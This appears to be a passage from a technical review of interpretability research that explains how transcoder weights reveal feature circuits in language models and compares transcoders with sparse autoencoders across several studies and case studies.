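The matrix transforms the direction that feature i writes, and the later feature j reads the result. If the head gives the earlier position an attention weight of 0.8, feature i has a strength of 2.0 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 0.8 × 2.0 × 0.5 = 0.8. The attention weight and the strength of feature i depend on the text, but the dot product still depends only on learned weights. A researcher can interpret it as how strongly feature i would excite feature j if the head attended fully to feature i's position.

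One can also do this calculation in reverse by multiplying eⱼ by the transpose of W. This gives the direction at the earlier position that would excite feature j through this head. A researcher can compare that direction with any earlier feature's decoder vector, or de-embed it to see which tokens the head would pass on most strongly. In the SAE study, Dunefsky and Chlenski de-embedded such directions for a feature that responds to the word "is" in texts about theology or politics. For one attention head, the top tokens included "mythology", "soul", "Divine" and "existential". That head apparently supplied the feature's context, while the token "is" excited the feature directly.

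With the attention weights fixed, every link between two features is linear, whether or not it passes through attention. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their version calculates a feature's effect without a linear approximation, unlike methods that rely on gradients through an MLP layer. However, holding attention fixed has a drawback that matters in some of the later tests.

Attention also increases the number of routes between features. In GPT-2 small, eight attention layers with twelve heads each lie between a feature in the first MLP layer and one in the ninth. Information can therefore go from one to the other directly, through any one of these 96 heads, or through several heads in succession.

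### Building a graph

The formula gives the features that directly excite feature j. The researcher then repeats the calculation with those features' encoder vectors to find what excites them, and so on back to the tokens.

To find the contribution of a longer path, multiply the first feature's strength by each connection along the path. Continuing the example from the table, suppose an even earlier feature Z has a strength of 1.5 and a connection of 0.8 to A, so it contributes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to A. A's connection to C is 0.3, so the path from Z through A to C contributes 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 of the 0.6 that C receives from A.

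There are far too many paths to list. If 50 features are active at each position in each layer, a 20-token prompt has 1,000 active features per layer, and up to a million pairs of features for every two layers. The MATS team uses a greedy search, meaning one that keeps the best candidates at each stage and never goes back to those it has dropped:

1. Choose the feature to explain, on one token of one prompt. Calculate the contribution of every earlier transcoder feature at every position, including contributions through attention heads, and keep the k largest. These are k paths of two nodes each.
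2. For each path, calculate what contributed to the feature at its far end, and multiply by that feature's effect on the original one. With the k largest contributions for each path, this gives k² longer paths. Keep the k strongest overall.
3. Repeat until the paths are as long as desired.
4. Merge the paths into one graph. A feature that appears in several paths gets the sum of its contributions in all of them, and so does each link.

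Error nodes account for the rest. With k = 5, a researcher never compares more than 25 paths at a time, and the final graph is small enough to read.

However, a greedy search can miss large influences that nearly cancel. Suppose one early feature contributes +5.0 to an intermediate feature and another contributes −4.8. The intermediate feature ends up barely active and contributes little to the result, so it drops out at the first stage and the researcher never sees the two influences behind it. The search can also miss a mechanism spread over many weak paths, since none of them would make the top k. The MATS team found at least one case where the search didn't capture everything the model was doing, while studying a feature that responds mostly to the word "caught".

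### Conditions on the calculation

On a single prompt, the contributions add up exactly to a feature's pre-activation, as long as the researcher also includes the biases and the transcoder's errors. They are less reliable for predicting what would happen if someone changed the model or the text. Most of the conditions on the method concern this difference between decomposing a pre-activation and predicting the effect of a change.

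The later feature has to be active. As Ameisen and colleagues note, strictly only its pre-activation is linear in the earlier features. Suppose feature C in the table has a bias of −1.2. On the first prompt, A and B contribute a total of 1.1, so C's pre-activation is −0.1 and C stays off. Their contributions then have no effect. Even when C is on, removing a contribution can lower C by less than the size of that contribution. With a bias of −0.4, C has a strength of 0.7 on the first prompt. Removing both A and B takes 1.1 from the pre-activation, but C can only fall by 0.7, to zero.

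The formula omits biases because they don't belong to any earlier feature. The feature being explained has a bias, every transcoder adds its constant vector b, and attention layers add constants too. These constants can be large. For the Python feature in the SAE study, the second attention layer's overall contribution was negative, mainly because of its constant output. A graph that shows only features would leave out such an effect or attribute it to an error node.

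Normalisation also complicates reading connections from weights. Before each layer, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall spread to keep its size manageable, so every contribution depends slightly on everything else in the stream. The MATS team measures the divisor on the prompt and then treats it as a constant. This is fairly harmless on one prompt, because the same divisor applies to every direct contribution to a given feature at a given position, changing their size but not their order. The approximation matters more if a researcher removes a large component of the stream, since the real model would then rescale what remained.

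The main evidence that holding the divisor constant is reasonable comes from the earlier SAE study, and it is mixed. For the "'t" feature, the researchers compared the gradient on a sentence ending in "doesn't" with gradients on sentences ending in five other words. The similarities ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 with normalisation held constant, and from 0.32 to 0.82 with normalisation included in the gradient. Nanda suggested that this is because rescaling a vector removes any change along its own direction, so a gradient that includes normalisation leaves out the component that matters if the feature makes up much of the stream. But when the researchers compared estimated contributions with the effect of deleting parts of the model, holding normalisation constant helped for some features and hurt for others, and for one that responds to "it is", the estimates stopped working altogether. They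 still recommended holding it constant where possible. The results may not carry over to transcoders in GPT-2, because the study used one- and two-layer models, in which a single token's vector makes up a large part of the stream, and its gradients went through real MLP layers.

The transcoder also has to be accurate. Any part of the MLP layer's output that it fails to reproduce can still activate later features, but that effect isn't attributed to any transcoder feature. If the transcoder produces the right output through a different computation than the MLP layer's, its connections accurately describe the transcoder but not the model.

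Only direct connections are fully independent of the input. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path from one feature to another: directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, and through other features. On a direct path, the earlier feature's contribution is its strength times a fixed number. Paths through attention also depend on the attention weights, and paths through other features depend on which of those features are on. A table of direct connections can therefore show a weak link between two features even when one strongly affects the other through attention or other features.

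Reading weights can also turn up connections that don't matter. Thousands or millions of features share the same stream, so their directions overlap, and two features can have a large dot product without any meaningful relation. If they are never active on the same text, the connection never affects the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They found that many of the strongest connections to a feature that predicts the names of games came from features with no clear relation to games. The MATS team obtained more readable connections in GPT-2 small, at least for the features it chose to study. Even so, anyone reading connections from weights needs some evidence that the two features are ever active together.

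## Experiments comparing transcoders with sparse autoencoders

Reading connections from transcoder weights is useful only if people can interpret the features and the transcoder imitates its layer accurately. SAEs are the obvious baseline. Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. They measure accuracy by either the squared error of the transcoder's or SAE's output or the rise in the language model's loss when that output replaces the real one. Accuracy falls as sparsity rises, so an accuracy figure means little without the corresponding sparsity.

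The SAE has an advantage because it receives the same output that it has to produce. The MATS team therefore expected transcoders to do worse, and they had done worse in Chalnev's earlier experiment.

### Chalnev's sparse copy

In *Sparse MLP Distillation*, Chalnev copied the second MLP layer of a two-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. His copy had 16,384 units, four times the number of neurons in the original layer. He compared it with an SAE of the same size that Lucia Quirke and Lovis Hendrich had trained on the same model.

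The copy was less accurate and less interpretable than the SAE. Even at the lowest sparsity penalty Chalnev tried, its reconstruction error was 3.30, against 1.08 for the SAE. He also looked at the text that most activated the first 50 units of each network and scored each unit from 0 to 4 by how well a single rule explained it. The SAE's features averaged 3.18.

In 29% of the copy's units, the decoder vector almost matched that of one of the layer's own neurons. There was about one such unit per neuron, and Chalnev called them "neuron simulators". They scored 1.15 on average, no better than the original neurons, while the other units scored 2.83. The simulators were active much more often and contributed most of the reconstruction of the layer's output. Raising the penalty shifted some of this contribution to the other units, but the total error rose, and eventually many units stopped activating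 at all.

This wasn't a controlled comparison. The SAE had a different sparsity penalty, based on the square root of each feature's strength, and Chalnev rated the features himself.

The reader who thought Chalnev needed a higher penalty had trained sparse copies of all four MLP layers in another TinyStories model, each with about 20,000 units. The strongest penalty in those runs was 16 times Chalnev's, by the reader's rough conversion. With that penalty, the neuron simulators almost disappeared, and nearly all the units that still activated seemed interpretable.

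The reader also measured how much of each layer's usefulness its copy preserved. Deleting the first MLP layer raised the model's loss from 1.13 to 3.72, while replacing it with its copy raised the loss only to 1.24, preventing 96% of the increase. The other three copies prevented 93%, 81% and 86%. For comparison, the reader cited 79% for an SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but noted that the set-up was quite different.

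So a strong penalty can apparently remove the simulators without ruining the model's predictions. But the reader didn't train an SAE on the same model, so the experiment doesn't address Chalnev's threefold gap in reconstruction error.

### The MATS team's comparisons

The MATS team first compared the two methods at one layer of GPT-2 small. It trained SAEs and transcoders with a range of sparsity penalties and plotted the language model's loss against L0. The two curves were nearly the same, though transcoders did slightly better. For *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the team repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. It replaced one MLP layer at a time and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size.

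The training settings favoured transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune everything separately, so they chose a learning rate by testing transcoders and used it for the SAEs too. They tried a separate range of sparsity penalties for each method, but they acknowledge that better settings might have put SAEs ahead. The results are therefore stronger evidence that transcoders roughly match SAEs than that they beat them. Transcoders' growing advantage on larger models might come from the shared learning rate, if it suited SAEs less well on those models.

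GPT-2 small is also an easy test. At the layer the team first studied, replacing the MLP's output with its average over the dataset raised the loss only a little, so even a crude approximation of the MLP would do fairly well there.

Replacing all twelve MLP layers at once was much harder. The loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token fell from about 2.8% to 1.5%. Keeping the original first and last MLP layers, whose transcoders had larger errors than the others, gave a loss of 4.06. The team called this decent fidelity, but nearly halving the probability of the correct token is a substantial decline. SAEs cannot be tested this way, because an SAE on a layer's output still needs the original layer to produce that output.

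The team also rated features by hand. It shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE at the same layer, then looked at the text that most activated each one. The raters learned which network each feature came from only after judging all 100.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
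| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, a difference of three features could easily be due to chance. The researchers who developed the method also did the rating, although hiding the labels limits how much this could have biased the ratings.

A bigger difference appeared among the interpretable features. Sixteen of the SAE's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's. This may be due more to the SAE's position in the model than to its training method. For the rating, the team used an SAE trained on the MLP layer's input, so that both networks' encoders would read the same activations. An SAE there has to represent which token is present, even if the layer doesn't use that information.

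The team trained the SAEs in the loss comparison on the layer's output instead, so it never tested the same SAE for both accuracy and interpretability. A sceptic could object that transcoders did not beat either type of SAE on both measures.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Neither Chalnev nor the MATS team reran the other's experiment, so any explanation of their opposite results is conjecture. The most likely explanation is tuning, because the better-tuned method seems to have won in each case. Chalnev compared a first attempt at sparse copying with an SAE that other people had trained, while the MATS team compared tuned transcoders with SAEs that used the transcoders' learning rate.

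The two experiments also measured accuracy differently. Chalnev mainly reported squared error, which counts every mistake in the output, even one that has no effect on later layers. The MATS team measured the effect on the model's predictions. These measures can rank methods in opposite orders, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction to the result. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, despite a substantially larger squared error. A sparse copy could similarly have a large squared error in Chalnev's test and still do well in the MATS team's.

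Another possibility is that sparse copies work poorly on small models trained on simple stories. The reader's results on a similar model make this less likely, as does a 2026 TinyStories experiment in which transcoders clearly beat SAEs.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, removed some of these uncertainties. They used TopK, which keeps the k most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising total feature strength. An SAE and a transcoder with the same k are therefore equally sparse. They trained all their networks with the MLP layer's output as the target, and ran both the accuracy and the interpretability tests on the same networks.

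They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear route from the layer's input to its output:

skip transcoder(x) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + Sx

Here S is a learned matrix. With only a few dozen features active, an ordinary transcoder can respond to only a few dozen directions in its input at a time, while a real MLP layer responds to many more. S can compute the part of this response that is roughly the same linear function on every input, so the features can represent the rest.

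To rate each feature, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read 40 examples of text that activated it and wrote an explanation. The researchers then tested whether the explanation could predict the feature's behaviour on other text. In the detection test, Llama had to pick out the passages that activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, it had to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test. The last three columns of the table give the percentage rise in the loss of the model being studied, so lower is better.

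| Model | k | Fuzzing: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss rise: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
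| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had more interpretable features than SAEs and higher detection scores. Explanations of transcoder features were also more accurate on text that activated a feature only weakly. This matters because strongly activating examples, the only ones Chalnev and the MATS team rated, can make a feature look more coherent than it is.

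However, plain transcoders were less accurate than SAEs. They raised the loss more at both settings and explained slightly less of the variation in the layer's output at five of the six Pythia-160M layers tested. The paper's accuracy argument against SAEs therefore depends entirely on the skip connection, which is why *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concentrates on skip transcoders.

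There are two reasons to be cautious about the loss figures. First, plain transcoders did worse with 64 active features than with 32. Extra features should help, so either the figures are noisy or the training went less well. Second, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B explained only 17% to 22% of the variance at the four layers tested, compared with 67% to 82% for skip transcoders. These SAEs may have been poorly trained, which would exaggerate the skip transcoder's lead on that model.

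The other benchmarks showed little difference between the two methods. Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to classify text by properties such as sentiment or language. Paulo and colleagues report similar results for SAEs and skip transcoders overall, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. On Gemma 2 2B, however, SAEs scored higher at all three layers with scores for both. The researchers also tested for absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. Those results were too noisy to show which method was better.

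The skip connection also has a disadvantage for circuit analysis. No feature represents its part of the layer's computation, so a researcher can calculate its contribution but has no feature to interpret. The calculation is simple because the skip connection is linear. An earlier feature i contributes fᵢ × (S dᵢ · eⱼ) to a later feature j through a skip connection between them, and the factor in brackets is the same for every input. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for circuit analysis because of their lower error, but they didn't test this.

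Google DeepMind's 2024 release of Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs, included another comparison on Gemma 2 2B. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the release reports transcoders as strictly worse than output SAEs at six layers of the model. Nanda co-authored the release and also contributed to the MATS team's finding in favour of transcoders. The Gemma Scope result is consistent with the finding that plain transcoders are less accurate on Pythia-160M, and it weakens the MATS team's suggestion that the advantage of transcoders grows with model size.

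A network can also get a high interpretability score without learning much about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE with partly frozen random components scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. Most of the differences that Paulo and colleagues found are much larger than this 0.02 gap, so they probably reflect real differences in how easy the features are to describe. They are weaker evidence that transcoder features are closer to the units the model computes with.

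### Comparisons from 2026

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this last point directly. They trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories in which each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and only the eight most active may fire on a token. This sparsity made the neurons fairly interpretable, so they could be used as ground truth to test which method recovered them. The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer with identical settings, including 8,192 features with eight active at a time.

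The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE. To measure recovery, the researchers took the direction each neuron writes, found the most similar decoder vector in the trained network, and averaged the similarities. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, where 1 would mean perfect recovery.

The comparison may favor the transcoder, because the layer was itself built like one and the transcoder could in principle copy it exactly. To address this, Korznikov and colleagues also trained networks with four or sixteen active features and with two other sparsity rules, none of which matched the layer's design. The transcoder did better than the sparse autoencoder in every case. With four active features, for example, its similarity was 0.66, compared with 0.38 for the sparse autoencoder.

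They suggest that an SAE can rebuild the output from any convenient combination of directions, while a transcoder has to match the layer's behavior on every input. It may also matter that the SAE receives only the sum of eight overlapping vectors and has to infer which eight they were, whereas the transcoder receives the input that determines which vectors the layer adds. Either way, this result is the best evidence that transcoders recover a layer's real units better than SAEs do. However, it comes from one layer of a small and unusual model, and ordinary MLP layers are much less sparse.

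*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similarly well-matched comparison on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. The researchers trained three transcoders and three SAEs, differing only in their objective, for each of the model's image and text streams at three depths. In all six cases, the transcoders were as accurate as the SAEs or modestly better at the same L0. These transcoders had no skip connection, so one isn't always necessary for matching SAEs.

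Together, the comparisons suggest that using a transcoder instead of an SAE sacrifices little accuracy and probably produces features that are easier to describe. Plain transcoders have ranged from somewhat worse than SAEs to clearly better, depending on the model and the training. Even if the two performed equally well, transcoders would be the better choice for tracing circuits.

Later work has confirmed part of Chalnev's result. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that all of them contained features that copied single neurons. In one transcoder, two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these copies made up 9% of the features but 64% of the activations. Shabalin had co-written the 2025 paper that recommended transcoders over SAEs.

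In the new study, Shabalin and Piotrowski are less dismissive of the copies than Chalnev was. They found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as a transcoder feature's, and that a copy typically fires about a third as often as its neuron. A copy may therefore pick out the more coherent part of the neuron's behaviour.

Some SAE features also copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of networks on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, and counted the features that appeared in both. With about 262,000 features, roughly 8% of a transcoder's features reappeared, compared with 5% of an SAE's. In the SAEs, 83% of the neuron copies reappeared, but only 1% of the other features did. Most features in both types of network therefore depend on the starting point, at least with TopK training. Transcoders of the same size trained with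 a different sparsity rule, JumpReLU, had about 67,000 recurring features. Most of these weren't neuron copies, and the researchers don't know what they represent.

If many of the reliable features are neurons, researchers also need to compare transcoders with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this in eight models, using 113 text-classification tasks. In every model, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single transcoder feature. Transcoders were far better at representing specific word pairs, such as "social security". For 76% of 1,500 such pairs, the transcoder feature that best detected the pair in Gemma 3 4B also activated most strongly on an example containing it, compared with 0% for neurons.

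A third alternative is to split up the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one such method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders when it replaced all four MLP layers of a model. The paper describes the comparison as arguably somewhat unfair to transcoders because the methods had different training objectives.

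## Case studies that read circuits from weights

Fixed connections between features should let a researcher learn what a model does in general, including on text that nobody has examined. The MATS team tested this on GPT-2 small by trying to work out what features respond to without reading any text that activates them. Anthropic later tried to read the connections among far more features in larger models and found most of these connections hard to interpret.

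### Blind case studies

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Someone who does this first may then notice only the circuits that fit the expected answer and overlook spurious ones. To avoid this, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses "blind" case studies with three rules:

- The researcher may not see the tokens in any prompt, and refers to prompts and tokens only by number.
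- The researcher may run the model on those prompts and use the resulting feature strengths and circuits, as long as the tokens stay hidden.
- The researcher may use anything calculated from weights alone, including de-embeddings, the lists of vocabulary tokens that most excite a feature directly.

The case studies use the hidden prompts to identify which earlier features matter and the weights to identify what those features respond to, so they don't test weights on their own.

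The team's main example is feature 355 in layer 8. (It numbers layers from zero, so layer 8 is the ninth of twelve.) Among 12,800 prompts, the team found 11 on which the feature's strength exceeded 11. It picked one where the strength reached 11.91 at token 37, and traced the strongest paths back:

1. Token 37 contributed through two layer 0 features whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and its strongest connections from layer 0 came from the same two features. The current token was therefore probably a semicolon.
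2. Token 36 contributed through a layer 0 feature with years such as 1973 and 1966 at the top of its list.
3. At token 35, the surname feature in layer 6 contributed. The team identified it from its connections to layer 0 features for Polish and English surnames.
4. Token 31 contributed through a feature for opening brackets.

On the first prompt, the team found a bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, which suggested an academic citation. On a second prompt, it again found the semicolon, bracket and year, along with a feature for words like "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The team guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations.

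The team then looked at the text. The strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was the first prompt the team had traced, and "(Robinson et al., 1984; Starkstein et al., 1988)". Some weaker examples were semicolons in other bracketed phrases, so the guess was right but slightly too narrow.

The team had inferred a surname at position 35, but in the real text that token is the comma after "Poeck". The surname feature was apparently active on the comma, presumably because attention had carried information about the name there. The team never found a comma feature, but this seems not to have mattered, because removing the comma from "(Leisman, 1976;" only lowered feature 355's strength from 12.5 to 12.1. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the strength was 4.9 with or without the comma, so the comma still made little difference, but the feature was less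 than half as strong.

### The restricted studies and the wrong guesses

Layer 0 features mostly respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active on a prompt is close to reading it. In "restricted" blind studies, the team also did not look at layer 0 activations. It could still check which layer 0 features connected strongly to an active later feature, but not whether those layer 0 features were active on the prompt.

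The team identified feature 6569 by tracing its inputs. At the last token of one prompt, its strongest contributor was a layer 7 feature with connections from layer 0 features for "interview" and "interviewed". Two tokens earlier, the connections pointed to "In", and one token before that, to words like "said", "allegedly" and "reportedly". Two more prompts gave similar results. The team guessed that the feature responds to phrases like "said in an interview", and the examples confirmed it.

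The paper's main text mentions nine case studies in one place and eight in another. Its appendix lists nine, of which two were ordinary blind studies and seven were restricted:

| Feature | Rules | Guess | What the examples showed | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Blind | Semicolons in academic citations | Same | Success |
| 235 | Blind | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
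| 1447 | Restricted | The single token "All" | Same | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | "Told" or "said" in an interview | Same | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | Same | Success |
| 6414 | Restricted | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | Same | Success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
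| 479 | Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader kind of local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

Seven of the nine guesses were at least mostly right. This is encouraging because the team says it selected the features at random, whereas most demonstrations in this field use features that someone already found interesting. But with only nine cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. All the features came from one layer of a small model, and the people who made the guesses also judged them. No one tried the same exercise with SAE features or neurons, so the studies show that the method can work, but not how much of its success is due to transcoders.

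For feature 479, the team traced three of the six prompts on which the feature was strongest, and "estimated" came up in all three. The team's resulting guess matched the strongest examples, but many of the weaker ones were quite different. In retrospect, the team thought the heavy involvement of attention heads should have suggested a feature that responds to context rather than to a particular phrase. It also found connections through attention harder to interpret than others, which makes such features difficult to study with this method.

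The team's guess about feature 235 was too broad. Its main contributor, a layer 7 feature, had strong connections from layer 0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so the team expected feature 235 to respond to synonyms too. But its strongest examples all used "caught" as a participle. The feature's strength was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0. The replacement removed most of the distinction, so even a perfect reading of the transcoders' weights would have misrepresented the feature in the original model.

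### The "greater-than" circuit

The team's other case study examined a behaviour that researchers had already analysed. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this behaviour, and had studied its neurons.

The MATS team first traced a single prompt. The circuit ran through layer 10 features that took their input from head 1 in attention layer 9, which agreed with the earlier work. The team then generated all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and picked the layer 10 features whose strengths varied most across them. It used only weights to calculate which layer 0 features would most excite these layer 10 features through the same head. The top de-embeddings of those layer 0 features included two-digit numbers, although such numbers make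 up only 100 of the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens. This result is the MATS team's best evidence that weights alone can reveal a meaningful connection, though the team had used prompts to choose the head and the layer 10 features.

The most variable features each respond to starting years in a certain range, raising the scores of later years and lowering the scores of earlier ones. This suggests that a few such features with different ranges add up to an approximate "greater than".

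The team also tested whether features describe the computation more compactly than neurons. It ranked the layer's features and neurons by how much they varied across the 100 prompts. For each k from 1 to 100, it kept only the top k features or the top k neurons and set the rest to zero. It then measured the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the starting year and earlier years.

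With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons, but adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made performance drop sharply. The team repeated the test without this feature and concluded that a handful of features recovers most of the original performance, while matching that takes many more neurons. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model.

Feature 5315 raises the scores of all years by about the same amount, and the team suggests that this might explain the harm. It can't be the whole explanation, because the measure depends only on differences between the years' scores, which an equal increase wouldn't change. The harm must come from small differences in how much the feature raises each year's score, or from its effect on later parts of the model. Leaving out a feature after seeing that it hurts makes the result look better than what the method alone would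 have produced. The comparison with fewer than 24 features doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one layer and one task.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possible example of why a few features can replace many neurons. They studied how Gemma 3 4B translates a Russian word for "red". None of the three neurons they examined in layer 22 represented only red: one also responded to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". They could approximately rebuild the decoder vectors of transcoder features active there by combining four neurons. They call this weak evidence that a transcoder can combine several ambiguous neurons into a clean concept.

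### How well weights predict contributions

In both kinds of study, the team used real prompts to decide which features to examine. They would need prompts less if the strongest connections usually contributed the most. As mentioned earlier, the team compared the top ten features ranked by connection strength with the top ten ranked by average contribution. They also compared longer lists, and the table shows how much the two lists overlapped at each length.

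| Later feature | Earlier layer | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12450, in layer 5 | 0 | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| 89, in layer 8 | 2 | 30% | 25% | 14% |

The team called the weights a decent estimator of average contributions. That seems fair for the first feature but generous for the second, which responds to letters in the model names of machines and weapons. Only 7 of its 50 strongest connections were among the 50 largest contributors. The team tested only these two pairs, both from its own investigations, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

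Connections would also be easier to read if there were fewer of them. Dunefsky tried to achieve this by penalizing the connections between transcoder and SAE features, but the idea didn't work in its simple form. It may have failed because the penalty grew with the connections' total size, and so rewarded any arrangement with small dot products, whether or not it resembled the way the model computes.

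### Interference in Anthropic's global weights

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections at a much larger scale, with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some connections made sense, such as those from features for specific kinds of harm to features for harmful requests in general. But they found most connections hard to understand, mainly because the weights leave out what passes through attention and many large weights are interference.

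Chance alone can produce a good deal of interference, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each transcoder has 24,576 features. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04, positive or negative. If a later feature's direction is compared with 24,576 random ones, the largest dot product will be around 0.15. Real features aren't random, but the same problem arises, and it gets worse as the number of features grows.

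The Anthropic team looked for connections that never have any effect by sampling 1,000 features and checking which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest one in a million connections, a significant proportion of the positive ones joined features that were never active together. The team considers this suggestive rather than conclusive, because a larger sample might have shown some of these pairs active together. Negative connections are harder to judge, because if one feature reliably suppresses another, the connection itself keeps the two from being active together.

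One remedy is to adjust each connection for how often its features are active together. For a per-layer transcoder, the team's preferred adjustment amounts to

adjusted connection from i to j = (dᵢ · eⱼ) × average of (fᵢ × fⱼ) ÷ average of fⱼ

The averages are over a large sample of text. If the two features are never active together, the product fᵢ × fⱼ is always zero and the connection disappears. The team tried this on the feature for predicting names of games, whose strongest raw connections included many unrelated features. Many of those dropped out, while related features, such as one about ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

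The adjustment moved some connections that were close to zero into the ranks of the strongest because their features are so often active together, so the ranking partly reflects which topics occur together in text. It also discards successful suppression, for the reason given above. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the adjusted values depend on the dataset used to calculate them, which limits their reliability as a weight-based method. This is a serious drawback, since the main reason to read weights was to avoid depending on a choice of inputs.

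### Addition

The other remedy is to study a narrow task and ignore features that play no part in it. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" in which a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of these prompts. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. They could plot how strongly each feature activated on a grid of all 10,000 prompts, giving a complete description of its behaviour on the task.

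With this restriction, most connections made sense. Some features detect a property of one of the two numbers, such as ending in 9. These feed "lookup table" features, which detect combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup features feed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. That feature also receives input from the lookup feature for numbers ending in 7 and 8. Other features estimate the sum's size in a similar way. For 36 + 59, one path determines that the answer ends in 5 and another that it is around 92, which together give 95.

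The lookup features are there because a transcoder feature can't detect a sum in one step. Before its threshold, a feature's total is one amount that depends on the first number, p(a), plus another that depends on the second, q(b), plus a constant. Suppose a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Leaving out the constants, which are the same on both sides,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

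If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So something has to combine the digits before a general "sum is 5" feature can exist.

The team checked the circuit for 36 + 59 by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place while still getting the tens digit from its estimate of the size. When the team suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The first result supports separate paths for size and final digit, but the second suggests that the exact numbers should not be read too closely.

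Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers know the right answer, can test every possible input and can describe each feature exactly. Even so, the team had mislabelled some of these features when working from ordinary text. For instance, it took a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be harder to catch with refusals or surnames, where nobody can draw a complete grid of inputs. The team also had to run the prompts to find the relevant features, so the addition case shows that the weights contain a readable circuit once its features have been identified by other means.

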